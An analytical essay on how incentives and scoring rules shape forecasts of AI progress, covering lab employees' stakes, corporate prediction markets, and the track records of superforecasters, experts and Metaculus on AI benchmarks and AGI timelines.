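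AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given a 2.3% chance. Suppose one of them had privately believed the chance was 40%. Under the Brier score, reporting 40% would have scored 0.36, better than the 0.95 for reporting 2.3%. Under reciprocal scoring, she would have earned more by reporting about 2%, and she would have been paid long before anyone knew that the group was wrong.

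The Bayesian truth serum might have encouraged one forecaster to say 40%, but the others would have honestly said 2%. Consensus resolution works better on a question like this because the panel can check whether the medal was won. It is less reliable for AGI, where panellists could rely on the same misleading benchmarks when they forecast and when they judge, and the people who predicted the panel's mistake would then win.

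### Does short-run accuracy carry over?

The remaining option is to identify people who are accurate on questions that resolve soon and trust their long-term forecasts. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a partial test. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on these with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

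This result shows that accurate and inaccurate participants held similar views, so knowing who is accurate wouldn't change the combined estimate much. It doesn't show that accurate forecasters are bad at judging distant risks, since nobody knows the answers yet. The test was also weak. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, and 38 questions measure a person's skill poorly, which pulls any correlation towards zero. With 169 participants, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.08, so the test could easily have missed a modest relationship.

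Testing long-range forecasts directly means waiting for the questions to resolve, and one study has done so. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare nuclear weapons, and which borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for educated non-specialists. On borders, specialists had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew with time about 2.5 times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons. This suggests that part of a real short-run advantage can last for decades.

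The study had only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. Fewer than a quarter of the borders in the study changed in 25 years. Benchmark records in AI often change in a month, so the finding that expertise about nuclear weapons lasted is limited evidence that expertise about AI will.

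The same study had a problem similar to the tournament's. In 1997, nuclear specialists gave a lower chance of nuclear war than non-specialists did, within 10 years (5% against 13%) and within 25 (11% against 18%). No war occurred, so the specialists scored better. But both groups gave almost the same probabilities for the next 50 years (29% and 30%) and 100 years (40% and 42%), so the specialists' better record couldn't narrow the uncertainty over those longer periods. If a war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse. Scoring forecasts over a long period in which the event doesn't happen may mostly reward low probabilities.

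Organisers can check whether a person's forecasts for different dates are consistent before they resolve. If the risk stays constant, a 10% chance over five years implies a 41% chance over 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵). Tetlock and colleagues found that most people raised their forecasts too little for longer periods, and that the nuclear specialists came closest to the correct pattern. A forecaster who gives human-level AI a 10% chance by 2031 and 12% by 2051 should be able to explain why the extra 20 years add only two percentage points. This check can expose careless forecasts, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

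Another approach is to measure skill better on short questions. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, argue that forecasting gets easier as news accumulates, so late errors suggest less skill than early ones. They prefer to weight the error on day t by t. Suppose a question lasts ten days, and one person is wrong by 50 percentage points for the first five days and exactly right for the last five, while another does the reverse. Both have an ordinary average squared error of 0.125, but the weighted average is 0.07 for the first person and 0.18 for the second.

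The researchers applied the new score to 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from the Good Judgment Project. It separated the teams of superforecasters from everyone else more clearly than the usual Brier score did. But training in probability and membership of an ordinary team, which had improved accuracy in the project's own analysis, had no detectable effect under the new score, possibly because it penalises people for days without a forecast, and training and team discussions take time.

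This may be a better way to find skilled forecasters, but it gives little evidence about who can predict what AI will be like in 2040. The questions were open for 112 days on average, and the score puts most weight on the final weeks, when someone planning years ahead no longer needs the forecast. Schuler and colleagues reply that a person who was right early and wrong later was probably just lucky.

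The new score may also reintroduce the flaw from the start of this section. Schuler and colleagues prove that it is proper, but they divide by the total weight of the days a question was open. If an early resolution shortens that period, the weights depend on the outcome. In Sempere and Lawsen's example, the first two weeks of a year would then have about 0.15% of the total weight if the question resolved No and all of it if the question resolved Yes. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% would do best to report almost 99%.

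## Lab employees and others with a stake in the outcome

An engineer at an AI lab may own shares that gain value when its models improve. She may also want investors or regulators to believe a particular forecast, and she may work on the model that a question is about. People outside the labs can have stakes too. A safety researcher may want forecasts to show a high probability of rapid progress because that helps persuade governments to act, and an economist who has called AI overhyped in print may want them to show a low one.

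A stake in the outcome can change a forecast in several ways. The forecaster may gain from the published number, use her score as insurance against an outcome that would hurt her, believe too readily what she hopes for, or influence the outcome herself. Some of these effects raise the forecast and others lower it, so a reader who knows about the stake may still not know how to correct for it.

### Gaining from the published number

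A forecaster who gains from a high published number will overstate her belief, as the first section showed. The same calculation in dollars gives the payment an organiser would need to stop her. Suppose the organiser pays k × (1 − Brier score), and moving her report from 0% to 100% would be worth B to her. If she believes q, her best report is

p = q + B/(2k)

or 100% if that is lower. With k at $1,000, B at $300 and a belief of 40%, she reports 55%. This costs her $22.50 in expected score payments and gains her $45. To keep her overstatement to one percentage point, the organiser would have to raise k to $15,000.

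B is probably small for a member of a large panel. The chief executive of a lab, by contrast, publishes forecasts under his own name, and they can affect how much money the lab raises and whom it can hire. Nobody pays him according to a Brier score. His only incentive to be accurate is his reputation for accuracy, and he may not lose much of it if a prediction fails three years later.

Whether people with a stake in a forecast gain by predicting fast or slow progress depends on who will use it. A lab raising money benefits if investors expect fast progress. But if the lab asks its staff whether a model has become dangerous enough to require costly safeguards, the convenient answer is no. Chen, Gao and colleagues study this problem for markets in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*. A trader with a stake in a decision that will be based on the market price may trade to move that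 price, even if she expects to lose money on the trade.

### Shares as a reason to understate progress

Owning shares in her lab can also give a forecaster a reason to report a lower probability than she believes. Suppose an engineer's wealth will double if her lab reaches some milestone this year. An extra dollar would matter more to her if the lab missed the milestone. Reporting a lower probability raises her score payment in that case and reduces it if the lab succeeds, so the payment works as insurance.

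Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a person's wealth. Under this assumption, a dollar is worth half as much to her after the milestone. With w at 0.5, the formula from the previous section, wq/(wq + 1 − q), turns her belief of 60% into a report of 43%.

Smaller payments don't solve the problem when a forecaster has a stake in the outcome. The statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that forecasters would value every dollar equally if the payments were small enough. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, found that this also requires the rest of the forecaster's wealth to be unrelated to the event. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, call this requirement the "no-stakes condition". They discuss lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes as ways of getting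 people to state probabilities, and all three can fail when the condition does not hold.

Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, prove that under any proper scoring rule, a forecaster who dislikes risk reports a lower probability if she gets a bonus when the event happens. They also tested this on 301 current and former university students in Burkina Faso. The participants estimated the probabilities of 30 results of rolling two ten-sided dice, so the researchers knew the true probabilities. The standard version paid up to 4,000 CFA francs (about $9) according to a quadratic score, and two other versions added a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened.

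The bonus lowered the probabilities people reported, and the larger bonus lowered them more. The effect was weaker than the theory predicts, with no obvious difference at the lowest probabilities. In two other versions, participants could also bet on the event. They tended to bet heavily on likely events while reporting lower probabilities for them, apparently so that a better score would offset some of the loss if the bet failed.

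Hedging is probably a minor problem in surveys of AI experts. If the engineer could earn a $100 bonus for accuracy, reporting 43% instead of her true 60% would be worth about $2 to her. Few people with valuable shares would bother to misreport for that. The problem could be larger in a real-money market, where an employee who can't sell her shares could buy thousands of dollars' worth of contracts against her own lab's success. The price would then be lower than the traders' beliefs justify.

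### When the forecaster can change the outcome

An employee who holds 10,000 contracts against a release by the end of June collects $10,000 if the model comes out in July. She may be able to cause the delay by raising one well-timed objection during testing. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, warn that an in-house market on a product release can reward sabotage in this way.

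Other employees will have bet on an early release and will have a reason to hurry. In *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) find that the two sides' efforts usually don't cancel out. Suppose an optimist thinks a project has a 40% chance of finishing on time and a pessimist thinks it has a 10% chance. If the optimist works hard enough to multiply the odds by 1.1, the chance rises by 2.3 percentage points by his estimate. If the pessimist puts the same effort into dividing the odds by 1.1, the chance falls by only 0.8 points by hers. The optimist therefore has more to gain and works harder, so the market makes the project more likely to finish on time.

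If the optimist and the pessimist both think success is likely, the pessimist's belief is closer to 50%, and she works harder than the optimist. In the model, the market therefore pushes the project's chances towards 50%, and the part of their effort that cancels out is wasted.

An organiser can remove the reward for sabotage by paying everyone a bonus if the model is released. Suppose each forecaster earns $100 × (1 − Brier score), plus $100 if the model is released. Somebody who gave the release a 0% chance gets $100 either way, and everyone else earns more from a release than from a delay. A forecaster who cares only about her expected payment still does best by reporting honestly, because the bonus doesn't depend on her report.

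But the organiser must pay this bonus to every forecaster. Shi and colleagues prove that with n forecasters, a method that never rewards harmful actions can cost on the order of n times as much as one that does. The bonus is also a stake like the one in Armantier and Treich's experiment, so it could lead cautious people to understate the chance of a release.

Sometimes a forecast changes the outcome. Suppose a lab has a 30% chance of reaching a milestone if nobody expects it to, and an 80% chance if everyone is certain, because investors and recruits follow the forecast. If the chance rises linearly with the forecast, the accurate forecast is 60%, because publishing 60% produces a 60% chance. Its expected Brier score is 0.24. Publishing 100% raises the chance to 80% and gives a better expected score of 0.20. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that proper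 scoring rules can reward this kind of manipulation and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids it. Most forecasters have far too little influence for this to matter, but a chief executive whose staff treat his forecast as a deadline may have enough.

### Prediction markets inside companies

A stake can also affect what people sincerely believe. They may join a lab because they expect fast progress, and then work with others who expect it too. A proper scoring rule rewards them for reporting this belief honestly, even if it is wrong.

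*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) provides the best evidence on how employees forecast their own company's success. It covers markets at Google, Ford and a basic-materials conglomerate, and an earlier version (2013) gives the figures in detail. Google let all its staff bet on quarterly goals, such as launching a product on time, and 1,465 people did so between 2005 and 2007. It converted their winnings proportionally into tickets for a quarterly prize draw worth $10,000, so traders had no special reason to take extra risks. Ford's market on weekly car sales was open only to staff with relevant expertise. At the third firm, 57 selected employees bet mostly on outside events such as commodity prices.

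The markets' forecasts had lower squared errors than the firms' own experts in every comparison:

| Firm | Subject | Expert forecast | Market's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Weekly car sales | Official sales forecast | 26% lower |
| Google | Demand for its products | Ranges chosen by an expert | 27% lower |
| Third firm | Economic figures | Ranges chosen by an expert | 8% lower |
| Third firm | Economic figures | Single threshold chosen by an expert | 9% lower |

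Ford's forecasters were the most serious competition, because the company uses their numbers to plan production. But the comparison covers only six models over 13 weeks, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. At the other two firms, the experts were only choosing ranges or thresholds for the bets and may not have tried as hard.

Google's traders were too optimistic, above all about deadlines. A contract that paid $1 if a project finished on time cost about 24 cents more than it turned out to be worth, after adjusting for other pricing errors. The traders showed no clear optimism about product quality or user numbers, and were somewhat pessimistic about outside news. The third firm's traders, who bet mostly on events they couldn't influence, showed almost no bias.

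People working on a project and their friends made 10% of the trades and tended to take the optimistic side, though the evidence is clearer for the friends. Recent recruits were also more optimistic than other staff. Most had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that they hadn't yet learned to treat Google's deadlines as goals rather than forecasts. Google advised teams to set goals they would meet 65% of the time.

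Some of this optimism could have been strategic. Google showed the prices on the home page of its internal website, so an employee could bet on her own project to impress her managers. But optimism also rose with the company's share price. After a 2% rise, contracts on good outcomes cost 3 to 4 cents more the next day, and the effect then disappeared. An employee has no obvious reason to try harder to impress her managers after the shares go up, so changes in mood better explain this part of the bias.

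The optimism faded over the two and a half years. Contracts on the best outcomes were about 21 cents too expensive at the start, but showed no sign of the bias by the end. Traders who had done well before bet against the bias, and those who had done badly were more likely to stop trading. Feedback from markets that closed every quarter probably caused much of this change. Lab staff can get similar feedback on release dates, but not on when human-level AI will arrive.

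Companies didn't always welcome the markets, even when the forecasts were good. At one Google meeting, a senior executive admitted that his team had failed for six quarters to hire a leader for a new project, and that the betting had been "extremely harsh". The team changed its plans and made the hire that quarter. Cowgill and Zitzewitz also know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it predicted trouble with a project, and one of those projects became a well-known failure. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes corporate markets' overall record as mixed.

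Managers may also ignore a market because they suspect that people with a stake in the outcome are manipulating it. In an experiment reported in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers relied too little on the market price when some traders were manipulators. Suspicion led them to choose worse policies even when nobody was manipulating the market.

### What lab staff and lab leaders predicted

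Murphy and colleagues found small differences between LEAP's industry respondents and its other experts, but their comparison could easily miss a large difference between lab staff and other experts. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for one of five leading AI companies. If those 20 gave probabilities 15 percentage points higher than everyone else's, and the other 56 didn't differ from the rest of the panel, the industry average would be only about four points higher. The response rate among lab staff was also low, so those who answered may not be typical of their colleagues.

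Lab leaders have predicted much faster progress than the panel did. Murphy and colleagues list several of their public statements. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. The same month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that artificial general intelligence would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious in August 2025, when he expected it in five to ten years, possibly towards the lower end of that range. Leaders of rival labs have similar commercial interests, so something else must explain the gap between Hassabis and the other two.

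The panel's answers aren't directly comparable, because LEAP's questions were about different things. Its "rapid" scenario for 2030 includes AI that outcompetes any human software engineer, develops new cures for cancer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose that scenario. The median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by the end of 2030, while Amodei said that AI could raise overall unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years.

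Few of the lab leaders' predictions have reached their deadlines. In December 2024, Elon Musk of xAI thought it increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. It didn't, on any ordinary reading of those words. Musk also put the probability that AI would surpass all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%.

Amodei's best-known near-term prediction is harder to score. In March 2025, he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. This wasn't true of the software industry that September. In October, he said it was true inside Anthropic and at some companies Anthropic worked with. He hadn't specified whose code he meant, so critics could count the prediction as a clear failure and he could count it as roughly right. A forecasting platform would have had to define whose code counted before anyone entered a probability.

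The panel has also underestimated AI progress. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of very difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so the model solved five, and a few lucky answers would have changed the score considerably. Even so, a panel with few lab employees had expected that score to take about five years.

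This is some evidence that lab leaders' forecasts reflect knowledge as well as self-interest. But the panel's forecasts can be too slow even if the leaders are wrong, and one benchmark can't show whether AI will surpass almost all humans by the end of 2027.

### Superforecasters on their own replacement

Lab leaders gain if people expect rapid progress. Some superforecasters earn money from forecasting, so they have the opposite interest when asked how soon AI will forecast better than they do. In LEAP's fifth survey, published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench in 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

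A forecast that goes against the forecaster's interest deserves some extra trust. Superforecasters also know the subject well, which may explain why they expected AI to reach parity so soon. Their predicted date was still too late if the institute is right that AI had probably reached parity by July 2026.

Good Judgment objected to the institute's description of Superforecasters as the "most bullish" group. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many of those who predicted an early AI win thought it would mean little. They cited the age of the human score, the many questions about weather, sport and financial data, and the number of AI systems that enter. One respondent wrote that, with enough attempts, some system would eventually win by chance.

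These objections are reasonable, even though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in making them, and the institute's full report includes several of them. That interest may have more influence on how Good Judgment presents the numbers. It says that superforecasters were "almost 50% more accurate" than the best AI system on market questions, with scores of 0.40 and 0.59. The AI system's error was almost 50% larger than the superforecasters', but that also means the superforecasters' error was 32% smaller, which sounds less impressive.

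### When knowledge outweighs bias

Lab employees see models months before the public does. This knowledge can improve their forecasts more than their bias worsens them, depending on the size of each effect. Suppose an insider overestimates a probability by 10 percentage points on average, and her other errors are typically 5 points. Her expected squared error is 0.10² + 0.05², or 0.0125. An outsider with no bias but typical errors of 20 points has an expected squared error of 0.04, so the insider is much more accurate.

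If the insider's bias is 24 points, as it was for deadlines at Google, her squared error rises to 0.06 and the outsider does better. An organiser who knows the size of the bias can subtract it, which reduces the insider's squared error to 0.0025. The organiser can't correct for the outsider's lack of knowledge in the same way, or by averaging the forecasts of many outsiders who haven't seen the new model.

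In Google's markets, project members and their friends didn't make systematic profits or losses, so their inside knowledge gave them no measurable advantage. Long-serving engineers at headquarters, most of whom weren't betting on their own projects, were less optimistic and earned more than other traders. A good insider to ask about AI progress might therefore be an experienced engineer who knows how labs work but isn't building the model in question.

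### What an organiser can do about stakes

Excluding people with a stake would remove their knowledge along with their bias. It would also be hard to do consistently, since the careers of policy researchers and economists can also depend on how important AI turns out to be. A narrower rule seems more sensible, such as barring people from questions whose outcome they can personally change.

Larger payments for accuracy discourage exaggeration by forecasters who gain from a high published number, but they don't correct sincere optimism, and they can make cautious people's reports less truthful. When Armantier and Treich multiplied the payments by ten, so that the maximum slightly exceeded a graduate's monthly starting salary, reports moved further from the true probabilities and closer to 50%.

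In another version, participants received a flat fee. Their reports were closer to the truth on average, but they made more random errors. A panel of several hundred people can average out random errors, so a flat fee might suit it better than a prize for accuracy. This may not carry over to AI forecasting, because judging dice takes little research, and somebody forecasting a benchmark with no reward for accuracy might just guess.

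A forecaster who works at a lab might hesitate to contradict her chief executive by saying publicly that the lab's next model will disappoint. Anonymity protects her, but her shares still give her a financial stake in the lab, and she can't build a public reputation for accuracy. An organiser can keep most of the incentive that reputation provides by recording each forecaster's accuracy privately and publishing only group results.

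Readers can learn from a disclosure who might be biased, but not by how much. Armantier and Treich cite a proof by Karni and Safra (1995) that no method can guarantee unbiased answers when the organiser can't observe the stakes. Even a full list of someone's shares leaves out her hopes of promotion and her friendships at work. Disclosure may also lead readers to dismiss a forecast that deserved attention, as the managers in the manipulation experiment did.

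Reporting results separately for lab staff is more useful, because readers can then compare the two groups as questions resolve. LEAP already records which respondents work at top labs, but there are only about 20 of them, so a single question would reveal only a large difference. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average of 20 people has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and a gap of less than nine points could easily be chance. Over dozens of resolved questions, a consistent bias would be easier to see, and the organiser could start to correct for it.

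## How well the different designs have predicted AI progress

Since 2021, forecasters have predicted AI benchmark results for cash prizes, points or fees. It is hard to tell how much these rewards affected accuracy, because the track records are short and forecasters working for different rewards mostly answered different questions at different times.

### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at UC Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a company that runs forecasting contests with cash prizes. One question concerned MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but Google's Minerva model reached 50.3%, a level they had not expected until about 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, they expected 57.1%, but the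 best model scored 67.5%. They overestimated progress on a third benchmark, which tests image classifiers on deliberately altered pictures.

Steinhardt later compared how well several groups had predicted the June 2023 benchmark results. The Metaculus crowd and his own forecasts did best, followed by AI experts recruited by Hypermind, and then Hypermind's general forecasters. The Metaculus crowd, working mostly for points, beat people competing for money. But the groups also differed in skill and knowledge, and a handful of benchmarks is too few to separate their effect from that of the prizes.

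In 2023, Metaculus reviewed its record on 64 resolved yes/no questions about AI (10,497 forecasts by 2,052 people) and 88 AI questions about a number or a date (13,683 forecasts by 1,114 people). On the yes/no questions, the crowd forecast had a Brier score of 0.207. Critics had called its performance "near chance" because it scored 0.237 on a smaller set of questions. Metaculus replied that a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

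That is an easy standard to meet. If 29% of the questions resolved Yes, someone who knew this and answered 29% every time would also have scored about 0.21. Judging the crowd's skill therefore requires knowing what share of the questions resolved Yes.

Metaculus also simulated the results for a perfectly calibrated crowd, which scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The real record is therefore compatible with good calibration, but 64 questions are too few to rule out fairly poor calibration. If they fall evenly into eight groups by probability, each group has eight questions. For eight independent events that each have a 70% chance of happening, the share that happen has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

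Metaculus scored numerical questions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). A forecast of a number implies a probability that the answer will fall below any given threshold, and the CRPS is the average Brier score over all thresholds in the question's range. Someone who is certain of an answer and misses by a tenth of the range scores 0.10. The crowd scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the range. The gap is very unlikely to be luck, but question writers choose the range, and an unnecessarily wide one makes the even spread easy to beat.

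Metaculus's second forecast gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the result towards the extremes. It did better on yes/no questions (0.182) but slightly worse on numerical ones (0.103). One of the review's writers explained that the crowd had been overconfident on the numerical AI questions it got most wrong, and that the push towards the extremes made this worse. The questions also covered funding, laws and export bans, so a good overall score is only partly evidence of skill at predicting what models can do.

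### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a cleaner comparison, because superforecasters and domain experts answered the same questions in the same months. It rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred:

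| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These figures are less bad than they look, because even a perfect forecaster wouldn't have given 100% to any of these results in 2022. If each percentage is the probability a forecaster gave to AI doing at least as well as it did, a calibrated forecaster's percentages should be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, averaging about 50% over many questions.

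If the four results were independent, a calibrated forecaster would assign them an average probability of 9.7% or less about once in 1,000 times, and 24.6% or less about 4% of the time. That would be strong evidence against the superforecasters' calibration and moderate evidence against the experts'. But all four results depended on the same advances in language models. If the results always moved together, the four questions would count as one, and the chances would be about 10% and 25%. The actual correlation is somewhere between these extremes, so the superforecasters probably did underestimate AI progress, but the evidence is much weaker than four independent misses would provide.

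Different rewards can't easily explain the gap between the groups, since both took part in the same tournament. The experts may simply have known more about AI. But they also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in climate technology, and there their forecasts were less accurate. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would have a price of $3.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster predicted $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide removed from the air by machines, the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Some of the experts' advantage on AI could therefore come from a general optimism about technology that happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate.

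Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend algorithm. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favours simple rules. Still, any claim that a reward system produces good AI forecasts should include a comparison with trend extrapolation.

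### Three hours by the end of the year

There is such a chart for METR's time horizon, probably the most widely quoted measure of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives them tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a human expert would need for each one. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model an 80% chance of success. A horizon of three hours refers to the time a human expert would need, and the model may finish such a task much faster.

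The record was 1.5 hours when LEAP's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Most of the increase that experts and superforecasters expected by the end of the year had therefore happened with more than seven months left.

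The experts' forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart had shown a doubling every four months. Extending that trend from 1.5 hours would have given about 6.4 hours by December. The experts apparently expected progress to slow. They were paid for accuracy, so a lack of reward does not explain their lower forecast.

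The median expert also expected a model to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours less than half a year after the May result.

METR's own figures have large errors, though. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts that model's 50% horizon by 40%, and errors in the human completion times may inflate the figures for the best models by a large but very uncertain amount (METR, 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). METR also doesn't test every model, and when it added Mythos, it had no estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A forecaster who understands AI perfectly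 could still lose points because of which tasks METR chose or which models it had time to test.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) was METR's next major update and used much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America, so the panel's forecasts for the end of the year were probably too low. The models did much worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

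The panel may have been closer to the truth about AI's usefulness at work than about the benchmark. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do inside companies. Using data from OpenAI and Google, he estimates that the companies' models reach 80% success only on real tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Some of the gap is expected, because METR times people who are new to a task, and a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. Naam thinks the gap is larger than this explains and is growing. A scoring rule rewards forecasters for predicting the measure named in the question, even if readers care about something else.

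### Forecasts about mathematics and AI research

LEAP ran its second survey in August and September 2025, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts and 58 superforecasters among the respondents. Victoria Bazir reports that the experts gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040.

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge solved one of these problems by proving the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof exists in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Anthropic has used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi in *AI #196*.

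The panel's score for the same event depends on the deadline. Its 60% forecast for 2040 gets a Brier score of 0.16, which is fairly good, while its 20% forecast for 2030 gets 0.64, which is very bad. If the experts had spread their 20% evenly over the years to the end of 2030, they would have given only about a 5% chance to a proof by November 2026. The question's wording also matters, because Metaculus' question about the same prizes requires the AI to work independently, so a proof by Claude and a mathematician might not count there.

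People who expected very fast progress have also been surprised. The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes dated forecasts and revises them in public. It has no scoring rule or prize, so its main reward for accuracy is reputation. In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

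Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in their most aggressive model. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times for the year. The blogger thinks both should have been less surprised, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

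This outcome is only an estimate, however, so forecasters in this case may be learning METR's best guess rather than the true figure. METR said the total acceleration could plausibly be from 1.3 to 3 times. At the bottom of that range, Greenblatt's forecast would have been about right. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

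Some forecasts have been accurate or too high. Metaculus' forecast of the best FrontierMath score for 2025 was close. Elon Musk's prediction for the same year was far too optimistic. Such cases get less attention than an unexpected gold medal, so a list of famous misses exaggerates how often forecasters underestimate AI.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, has a fuller list of its own predictions. Of 59 from the 2018 to 2024 editions, it counts 31 as correct, 8 as partly correct and 20 as wrong. Of ten more from 2025, it counts two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. The predictions did not include probabilities, so nobody can calculate their calibration. The 53% success rate for the 2018 to 2024 editions would be impressive if each event had a 20% chance of happening, and poor if each had an 80% chance.

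### Current dates for human-level AI

The published dates for human-level AI differ by decades, but they are also based on different definitions. The figures for Metaculus and prediction markets in this table come from Sarma and colleagues (early 2026).

| Forecasters and reward | When | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, paid for taking part | 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 (median) |
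| Prediction markets, trading profits | Early 2026 | AGI, under varying definitions | 2030s |
| Metaculus, mainly points and rankings | 2025 | AGI, defined by a list of tests, some including robotics | Around 2030 |
| LEAP experts, fees and accuracy prizes | Spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that affordable AI beats 90% of professionals at most non-physical work | 2050 (median, if it happens before 2100) |
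| LEAP superforecasters, fees and accuracy prizes | Spring 2026 | As above | 2047 (median, if it happens before 2100) |
| AI Futures Project, reputation | November 2026 | A company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, reputation | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

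The LEAP date assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On that assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of 40% by 2050 and 50% by around 2057, so quoting 2050 without the condition makes the experts sound about seven years more optimistic than they were. The overall figures are approximate, because the medians of two answers needn't come from the same person.

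The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, whereas LEAP's experts had to allow for regulation, wars and anything else that might cause a delay. AI could also replace human AI researchers years before it can do 90% of the work in every office occupation at a reasonable price.

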